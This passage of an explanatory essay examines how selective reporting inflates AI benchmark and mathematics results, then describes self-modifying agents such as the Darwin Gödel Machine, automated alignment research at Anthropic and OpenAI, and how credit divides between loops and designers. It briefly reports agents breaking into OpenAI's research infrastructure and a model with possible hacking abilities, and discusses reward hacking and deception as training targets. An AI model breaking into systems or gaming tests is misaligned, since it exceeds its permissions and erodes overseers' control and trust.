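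A held-out test, meaning one that played no part in choosing the run, removes this illusion. The winning run is no better than the others, so its expected score on new questions is still 50. But if a developer tries all ten runs on the held-out test and reports the highest score, luck inflates the result again.

Choosing a reporting plan in advance also keeps selection from inflating the score. If the developer commits to reporting the first run, its expected score is 50. Reporting the average of all ten runs is better still, because the standard deviation of that average is only 2 ÷ √10, or about 0.6 points.

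Real runs are seldom exactly equal, so some of the winner's lead is usually real. If half of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between the runs and half from luck in testing, the best of ten still appears 3.1 points ahead, but its lead should shrink to about 1.5 on a fresh test. Choosing that run therefore raises the reported score by about twice as much as it improves the system.

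### Random seeds in deep reinforcement learning

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning ran into this problem before language models came to dominate the field. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues examined how far results on popular simulated-movement tasks depended on the code, the settings and the random seed. In their most surprising demonstration, recounted in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), they ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Every paper they reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

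The demonstration proves only that such a gap can occur. If each run has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a gap of 2.5 points or more would occur about one time in twenty. A field that publishes many comparisons will contain a fair number of such gaps.

Henderson and colleagues recommended averaging over many seeds "unless random seed selection is explicitly part of the algorithm". That exception covers some improvement loops. If a loop itself trains ten copies and keeps the best, researchers can fairly report the best copy's score on a fresh test, provided they also count the resources used to train the other nine.

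### Measuring the baseline properly

By 2025 the same weakness had reappeared in work on mathematical reasoning. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested finished models repeatedly, changing only the seed that governs how a model samples its answers. Choosing a different seed can't improve the model, but on small tests scores still moved by 5 to 15 points. The 2024 AIME has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points.

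Other choices had effects of a similar size. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on a different computing cluster moved them by up to 8.

The researchers then retested published models under one procedure, with ten seeds for each small test. The models in the first group in the table started from a small model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text from R1, and those in the second started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Other teams had then trained them further with reinforcement learning.

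| Model | 2024 AIME | 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's small model, no further training | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| With Open-RS2 training | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| With FastCuRL training | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| With DeepScaleR training | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no further training | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| With Oat-Zero training | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| With LIMR training | 30.7% | 7.8% |

Scores for DeepSeek's small model had a standard deviation of 4.8 points on the 2024 competition. By the formula above, the expected best score from ten tests of that model is about 36.1%, close to the average result of the two strongest retrained versions. A team that compared its own best score with another team's average could therefore report a large gain from training that did nothing. The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically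 significant improvement.

One of their summary claims, that recent methods do not significantly outperform the small model, goes too far in the other direction. They base it on the improvements falling within the range of the small model's individual scores, but an average of ten tests varies much less than a single test. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points is about three times its standard error, and almost all of it carried over to the 2025 competition. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat DeepScaleR as a real exception.

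The Qwen results show why a fresh test is needed as well as more seeds. LIMR's ten-point gain on the 2024 competition remained after averaging over ten seeds but disappeared on the 2025 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, which can happen when developers repeatedly choose settings and checkpoints that do well on one familiar test. Memorised questions are another possible cause. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark MathArena from newly held competitions because older ones are widely available online. The 2025 competition was also harder for these models, so a modest gain would be harder to see.

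Reinforcement learning did produce lasting gains on larger tests when it started from a base model. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% without further training and 76.5% to 79.4% after three kinds of reinforcement learning. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, which had been trained to follow instructions and answer questions, scored 82.9%. The base model is an easy baseline to beat, so researchers who leave out the instruction-tuned version are selecting the comparison as well as the result.

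Careful measurement can also raise the baseline. In Wang and colleagues' single-problem experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 51.7%, using settings tuned for each model. The gain over that baseline would be about 22 points instead of 38, although the trained model might also have scored higher with tuned settings. Tuning is a form of selection, so a comparison is fair only if the baseline is tuned as much as the new method.

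### Three papers for a workshop

Selecting among outputs raises a different problem when nobody can score them exactly. Sakana AI's automated research system runs experiments and writes whole papers about them. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes how the system works without the human-written code templates that the first version needed. The system searches a branching tree of experiments and continues from the programs that have worked best so far. All of that selection happens inside the system and improves its output.

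People made the final selection, picking three of the generated papers to submit to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored one above the average threshold for acceptance and the other two below it.

An AI system did write a paper that passed a workshop's review, however many others it wrote. What this implies about a typical paper depends on how many papers were in the batch and how well people chose the three to submit. If they chose no better than chance, about a third of the batch might pass. If they chose perfectly, the accepted paper was the only one that could pass, which would be 10% of a batch of ten or about 2% of a batch of sixty. The pass rate would lie somewhere between these extremes, but three submissions are too few to estimate any rate closely.

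The people who chose the three papers did a job that the system would otherwise have had to do. A laboratory that wanted one good paper from such a system without human readers would need an automatic reviewer as good as those people.

### Two of 68, or five

In mathematics, a proof checker can make this selection. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which a model must prove or disprove in Lean. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. In the official run, each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

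Epoch AI also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all its attempts, the model solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official score is therefore 3%, although the model solved 7% of the problems at least once. Luck explains only part of the difference, because every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, too much for the official budget. Spending more per attempt probably mattered at least as much as trying again.

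The cost of a solution depends even more on which attempts are counted. The cheapest successful attempt on each of the five solved problems cost about $317 on average. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, because Epoch AI also made 172 attempts on problems that the model never solved. Successful attempts account for less than 3% of the total. A reader who saw only the five proofs and their costs would greatly underestimate the cost of using the model for research mathematics.

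All five proofs are sound as far as the checker can establish, and the extra attempts do not change that. Epoch AI left them out of the score because the conditions varied, but published them because a solution to one of these problems is interesting however it was found.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain why they fixed the list and the budget beforehand. They cite a lecture in which Terence Tao said of AI mathematics that "Successes are announced and failures are not," and they call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Tao also complained that the evidence usually leaves out the cost and the amount of human guidance.

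Even when researchers report every attempt, they have to decide what counts as a success. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements that a public collection then had in Lean. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. These came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved, because some statements covered only part of a problem or a variant of it.

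### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's announcements have become more informative but still include little about failed attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on open problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but the company did not disclose how many or what those attempts cost.

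On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. This time there was a total to compare them with, because Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the results came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. It also reports that most of the results followed one fixed procedure. The exceptions included work on the Riemann zeta function, and people edited that paper for readability.

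Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but the true success rate could be higher or lower. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as the ones OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. The model may have solved some of the other 3,600 or so problems in ways OpenAI thought minor, which would make the rate higher. Errors in the published results would make it lower. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean.

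Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI released no data on which problems the model failed to solve. Such data would let mathematicians see whether the failures cluster in certain fields, or among problems that need new ideas instead of known techniques. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families, all of them successes.

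Counting failed attempts also raises the estimate of computing time per published result. OpenAI reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. If failed attempts took as long, 4,000 attempts would have used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per published family. Failures may well take longer, since every unsuccessful attempt in Epoch AI's official run used its whole budget.

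The human contribution to each success is harder to establish. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that such claims should count as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Even if the claim is true, OpenAI could have given the same prompt to several agents and reported only the successes.

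In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes part of a prompt that told the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open. When a model with those instructions fails, it may produce a confident but false proof. For results without a Lean version, some person or program had to separate the correct proofs from the false ones, and this sorting would be a substantial contribution.

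OpenAI had consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), about the release. Engadget reports that the panel's guidelines asked for the prompts and the computing costs, and that OpenAI disclosed neither the prompts nor the computing time for individual problems. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) also asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians cannot use.

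Researchers have less room for this kind of selection when outsiders choose the list of problems beforehand. For *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in a set that other mathematicians had written, so readers knew from the start how many problems the model had been given. Bloom's list also offers a rough check on the October release. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them through that release. The other 51 remain on the list as unsolved, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of them its model attempted.

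### Why selection can be fair

Scientists routinely choose among candidates. Chemists screen thousands of compounds to find one drug, and mathematicians discard most of their attempted proofs. Nobody expects a journal article to list every idea that failed. If the aim is to find a proof, an automated search that succeeds once in a thousand tries has still met that aim.

This defence works best when the chosen result then goes through a reliable check. The number of attempts doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, so a reader who cares only about the theorem can ignore that number. But the benchmark score of 53.1 from the best of ten runs is that high partly because there were ten runs, and a reader who doesn't know this will misjudge the system. The number of attempts also matters when a developer uses a valid proof as evidence of what a model can usually do, or of what a solution costs.

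Developers can disclose the number at little expense, since they already have it. Techno-Science's *This AI combs through thousands of articles* describes how the system FAR searched the literature on combinatorics for open problems and tried to solve them:

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 4,717 |
| Answers that the system presented as new | 1,050 |
| Answers that AI checkers accepted | 598 |
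| Results interesting enough to show to mathematicians | 77 |
| Results that the researchers examined themselves | 15 |

All 15 were correct, though another mathematician had already published one of them. The 77 results are 1.6% of the problems attempted, but the system did most of the selection itself, which improved it by saving people from reading about a thousand answers.

The last step needs more caution, even with every number disclosed, because the researchers examined the 15 results they found most interesting. A perfect record on those 15 doesn't establish that the other 62 are correct. To estimate how often FAR's final results are right, the researchers would have to check a random sample of all 77.

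## What do people still do when AI systems carry out AI research?

In most of the loops described so far, people designed the loop and the system improved something inside it, such as a model's weights or a collection of programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a 2025 system, rewrites some of the code that runs it. More recently, AI agents have begun to plan and run experiments on other models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of the companies' work agents now do. People have handed over much of the programming and some of the search for methods, but they still make most decisions about what the research is for.

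### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

The proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires are impossible in practice for a system built on a language model, so the DGM changes its code first and then tests the result. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started it with one simple coding agent. The agent's scaffold gave a language model two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite a whole file but not part of one. The system then repeats four steps:

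1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents produced so far.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

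The choice of parent depends on a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−10 × (score − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working children)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose one agent scores 50% and already has four working children. Its weight is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. Another scores 40% and has no children, so its weight is about 0.27, and it is nearly three times as likely to be the next parent. Weak agents also keep a small chance, which is useful because a change that lowers the score may become helpful after a later change. This happened twice among the ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench.

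Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agents had gained a tool for editing part of a file, and had begun making several attempts at a task and using another model to choose the best. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

The Polyglot scores came from only 50 tasks. When the researchers tested the first and best agents on the full benchmark, the first scored 14.2%, almost the same as before, but the best agent's score fell to 30.7%. Such a drop is expected after picking the highest of many noisy scores. The gain of 16.5 points is still large.

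### What the ablations measured

The researchers removed two parts of the design, one at a time. In one version, the original agent made every modification, so improvements in later agents did not help produce the next generation. The other version had no archive, and each new agent started from the latest working one. A third version kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

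| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

A fixed agent achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. Self-modification in the strict sense, where an improved agent makes the next improvement, accounts for the other 11. The rule for choosing which agents to modify mattered almost as much, since replacing it with a greedy one lowered the score by 10.3 points. People wrote that rule, and the DGM could not change it.

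These differences are less certain than they appear in the table. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each of the two main ablations cost about $10,000, so equal spending might have narrowed the gaps. High costs also discourage repeat runs. The researchers ran the full system three times on Polyglot and it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain a ten-point difference there. They report no similar repetition for SWE-bench.

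There is some further evidence that better agents are better at modifying themselves. About 51% of the agents that the full system produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change.

### What the designers held fixed

The DGM could rewrite its tools, prompts and workflow, but several important parts stayed outside its reach:

- the language models, whose weights never changed
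- the benchmarks and the procedure for scoring agents on them
- the archive and the rule for choosing parents
- the o1 model that suggested improvements, and its prompt
- the time limits, the isolated environment and the number of rounds

The prompt for o1 contained advice as well as instructions. It said that tools should work on any project, that the agent was already good at choosing the right tool, and that its code should avoid loops that might never end. The prompt also included the hidden tests for the task that the parent had failed. This could have let o1 suggest changes tailored to the tests, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues checked the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of it.

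There is some evidence that the agents' improvements carry over to other benchmarks and models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot raised two other models' scores on that benchmark by only 1.2 and 1.3 points. The researchers present these gains as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, which is a generous interpretation of such small gains.

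### Making the improvement procedure editable

The DGM relies on its task, programming, also being the skill it uses to modify itself. An agent that became better at writing poetry, for example, would not necessarily become better at editing its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, address this by putting two agents in one program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent modifies the program, including the meta agent itself.

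Its designers tested this system on programming, paper review, reward design for robots and grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics. On Polyglot, its gains were comparable to the DGM's, although it had not been tailored to programming. It also added a persistent memory and a record of past performance to its own improvement procedure. Programs that had evolved on paper review and robotics also produced good agents for mathematics grading, and an ablation showed that nearly all of this benefit came from the meta agent. This transfer is better evidence that the system learned how to improve than a higher score on the original tasks would be.

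People still fixed the models, tasks, evaluation and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

Other systems let the AI change different parts of the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Gödel Agent, which changes its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools during a programming task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups Gödel Agent with hyperagents because both can edit the procedure that makes the modifications. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the researchers themselves improved the selection rule, which evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform and so might favour a mediocre agent that produces excellent successors.

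### Agents that repair other models

In August 2026, Anthropic released *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study in which agents did research on models other than themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked the agents to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

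Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier results, searched the literature, chose a training method and wrote a short paper about it. Another copy of Claude then checked the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes, and separate software scored the result. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped.

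For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gaps they closed on three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be about 57%, but the geometric mean would be 40%. This choice of formula discourages methods that neglect one of the benchmarks.

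The agents improved all ten behaviours. The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For each behaviour, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The claim that the methods preserved the models' general abilities is weaker. The researchers rejected a method only if its score on one of three ability tests fell clearly below the original model's. Because the tests had so few questions, a score could drop by about 11 points and still pass. On the instruction-following test, scores fell for all ten reported methods, and five fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but all ten together probably are not. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand tries. The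 researchers write that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that abilities are unchanged.

### Who set up the research?

People made most of the decisions that defined these ten projects. They chose failures that other researchers had studied widely and that a deployed model might plausibly show. They selected the benchmarks, reading about 25 questions and 25 model responses for each one before accepting it. They chose target models with plenty of room to improve, and designed the score, the ability check and the limits on training. The agents' instructions also included a one-line hint for improving on each benchmark. For one test of whether models invent facts, the hint was to answer using only what the passage says.

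The agents usually chose their own starting methods, but from a literature that people had written. Before the experiments began, four other agents searched for relevant papers and wrote a recipe for reproducing each method they found. In the sycophancy project, 98% of the proposed methods followed a technique from a 2023 paper. When the researchers removed the literature survey from this project, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each version only once, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

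In 30 further runs, the researchers gave the agents a human expert's idea to start from. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude that current agents may not need such guidance, but point out that the comparison doesn't test whether human ideas help, because the agents in both sets of runs read the same human research. The experiment suggests only that one more idea from an expert adds little to a good survey of the field.

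### The comparison with 28 researchers

The expert ideas came from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours to develop a proposal, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long would cost about $130 at the study's figure of $4 per agent-hour, excluding the cost of training the target models. The human researchers received $150 an hour.

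Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison between the agents and the researchers, for two reasons. The agents saw each method's score and could adjust the next one, while the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing any results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150. Anthropic sees the study more as evidence for a division of labour in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them.

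Anthropic's summary of the results can still make the difference look larger than it was. On deception, it reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but Claude's figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the human figure averages all six proposals. Anthropic also compares the best method on each side, and there Claude is only 20% ahead.

The best human and machine ideas for reducing deception were also similar. Both involved training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. The test would be fairer if the researchers could run experiments for as long as the agents, or if each agent had only one attempt.

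Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried a task closer to Anthropic's own work, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agents found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. People narrowed this task further by letting the agents create training data but not new training methods. The agents also optimised directly for a score that covered only the ten failures, whereas Anthropic's normal training has to achieve many other things as well.

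### When no benchmark can decide

The study deliberately used problems that a benchmark could score. An earlier project at Anthropic had done the same with one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers on this problem, and concluded that automating this kind of research was already practical.

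Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that their results may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because people's judgement is flawed and the agents' errors can pass undetected. In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu similarly report that automated researchers produce fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit.

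In the August study, people had already defined a numerical score for each problem, which the agents could use to compare about 150 methods. Without such a score, an agent has to recognise weak results itself or leave that to an expert.

### How much of Anthropic's own work does Claude do?

Chen, Wang and Qu summarise an Anthropic essay on recursive self-improvement. The essay describes a spectrum that starts with people writing all the code and moves through chatbots that help with programming, agents that program on their own, and agents that delegate work to other agents. At the far end, agents would design and train their own successors.

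According to the essay, current systems are far along this spectrum in carrying out work, but choosing which problems matter is still a bottleneck. This is the company's own account, and Chen, Wang and Qu use it to frame their survey, not as evidence.

Surveys that ask employees how much AI helps them may not be reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also criticises Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

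Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. Checking that code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), because people cannot review it as fast as Claude writes it. The article calls this a case of Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the other parts allow. For example, if a project needs five days of writing and five of human review, writing the code ten times as fast reduces the total from ten days to five and a half, with five of them spent on human review.

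### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

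By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were together running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day for agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure how much researchers use agents, but an hour of an agent's time may produce much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

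OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeed, and used an AI classifier to sort tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. The figures exclude tasks whose outcome was unclear, and these may well include the research that is hardest to judge. An intervention could be anything from a brief clarification to rescuing a failing task, so the count doesn't measure how much work people did.

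OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities. Writing code was the largest category in January. By August, technical help and monitoring experiments had also grown considerably, and one team had stopped holding sessions where researchers could ask for help with their experiments.

High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output. This measure probably understates the agents' contribution to planning, because a decision between two projects can fit in one sentence, while the code for either may run to thousands of lines. Better evidence is OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

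### Which decisions remain with people?

The table compares who does what in three of these cases.

| Task | Darwin Gödel Machine | Anthropic's alignment agents | OpenAI's research organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People | People |
| Proposing methods | o1, with human advice in its prompt | Claude, drawing on published research | People and agents |
| Writing code and running experiments | Agents | Agents | Increasingly agents, often with human help on longer tasks |
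| Judging significance | People | People | People |
| Allocating computing power | Fixed rules that people wrote | Agents, within fixed limits | People |
| Deciding to stop | People, in advance | A rule that people wrote | People |

Choosing a research question is difficult to automate partly because there may be no way to score the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that some alignment failures are so new or rare that no benchmark exists for them, and their agents could not have worked on these. Someone first has to notice the behaviour and decide that it matters. Chen, Wang and Qu similarly argue in their survey that better verifiers could help a system choose between research directions but would not identify what is worth evaluating.

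People also have to judge which results matter. Anthropic's agents proposed 1,601 methods, each with a short paper so that people could understand it without repeating the experiment. The scores could rank these methods but couldn't show whether a method taught researchers anything new, or whether an improvement on a small model was worth trying on a product.

AI systems now make some of the decisions about how to allocate computing power. Anthropic's agents decided which ideas deserved a 30-minute training run, and the DGM used a formula to select which agents to develop further. In both cases, people had set the overall budget. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect these choices to become harder when a single experiment takes days, because an agent will no longer be able to try hundreds of ideas.

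Software can stop work by itself if someone has written the rule in advance, such as to stop after 48 hours or when progress stalls. Rules for unexpected events are harder to write. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had broken into its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. In August it restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the week after those restrictions, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2%. OpenAI's researchers quickly used about 85% of the freed computing power for other models, so total use hardly changed.

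## How can credit be divided between a loop and its designers?

Lenat divided the credit for Eurisko's victory 60/40, which gave a single answer to three questions that can have very different answers: what caused the win, who deserves recognition for it, and what would happen next time without the people. Lenat and his colleagues wrote 146 frames about the game. Eurisko could not have simulated a battle without them, so they were a necessary cause of the win. Lenat and his colleagues also deserve recognition for the skill it took to write them. But anyone who enters the same game again can reuse the frames, so a forecast of the human work needed for the next fleet should not include writing them.

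Percentages for newer systems have the same problem. If one person says a loop did 90% of the work and another says 10%, they may be answering different questions.

### When causes have no separate shares

In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that a joint result often cannot be divided into shares among its causes. He gave the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin was criticising attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. He argued that when the effect of one depends on the other, nobody can assign some inches of a person's height to genes and the rest to upbringing.

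He contrasted this with a question statisticians can answer, which is how much of the variation in a trait across a population is associated with genetic differences. The answer depends on the population. If ten laboratories all use the same verifier, the verifier explains none of the variation in their results, even if every loop would fail without it.

In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober asked when an effect can be divided among its causes. In Newtonian physics, each force on an object has a definite effect of its own and a law for adding forces gives the total, so it makes sense to ask how much of the object's acceleration comes from gravity. Genes have no comparable effect of their own, because a seed without any environment doesn't grow. Sober also distinguished how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made. The difference can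 have a definite size even when the contribution doesn't, but only relative to some alternative, such as the same seed in poorer soil.

The parts of an improvement loop interact in much the same way. A model learns nothing about a problem from a perfect verifier if all the model's attempts fail, and problems written by people are more useful to a loop that can check the answers.

### Why Eurisko's shares come out at 50/50

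In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a result among its contributors, even when their effects interact. Each contributor's share is the amount they add to the result when they join, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time. The shares add up to the whole result. A contributor who adds nothing in any order gets nothing, and two who always add the same amount get equal shares.

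Lenat said that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone. If so, whichever joins second adds the whole victory, and whichever joins first adds nothing. The Shapley value averages each one's contribution over both orders, so it splits the credit 50/50. Measuring what is lost when one of them is removed doesn't separate them either, because removing either one loses the whole victory.

To get 60/40 from outcomes, at least one of them must have had some chance of winning alone. If the two together were certain to win, Lenat's share would be:

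Lenat's share = (1 + his chance alone − Eurisko's chance alone) ÷ 2

A 60% share for Lenat requires his chance of winning alone to be 20 percentage points higher than the program's. For example, he might have won one tournament in five without the program, while the program would never have won without him. By his own account, both chances were zero.

The result also depends on who counts as a contributor. If an analyst lists Lenat the programmer, Lenat the morning editor and Eurisko as three contributors, and all three were necessary, each gets a third of the credit. Lenat's total rises to two-thirds, although nothing about the tournament has changed.

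### A loop with human problems and a human verifier

In this invented example, some parts are useful but not essential. A loop, L, raises a model's test score by 2 points when it runs on its own crude problems and marks its own answers. The gain is 8 points with human-written problems, P, 10 with a human-written verifier, V, and 20 with both. Without the loop, the problems and the verifier produce no gain.

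Removing the loop eliminates the entire 20-point gain. Removing the human problems reduces the gain by 10 points, and removing the human verifier reduces it by 12. These reductions add up to 42 points, more than twice the gain, because several parts can be necessary for the same point, and the sum counts that point once for each of them.

The Shapley value avoids this by counting every point once in each order:

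| Order of joining | Loop adds | Problems add | Verifier adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, problems, verifier | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Loop, verifier, problems | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Problems, loop, verifier | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Verifier, loop, problems | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Problems, verifier, loop | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifier, problems, loop | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 10.33 | 4.33 | 5.33 |

The averages add up to 20 points, of which the two human inputs receive 9.67, or 48%. This is a reasonable way to share a prize, but it is more doubtful as an account of causes, because it gives equal weight to six orders of adding the inputs, none of which actually happened. Four of the six start with human problems or a human verifier, before there is a loop that could use them.

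The shares also depend on the baseline, which is the situation the analyst compares the result with. The analyst could take the loop as given and divide only what people added to it, or could assume that a laboratory without human-written problems would use good machine-written ones instead of crude ones. In the last row of the next table, these good machine-written problems bring the gain to 6 points without the human verifier and to 17 with it.

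| Baseline | Loop | Problems | Verifier | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop, problems or verifier | 10.33 | 4.33 | 5.33 | 48% |
| The loop already running alone | 2 | 8 | 10 | 90% |
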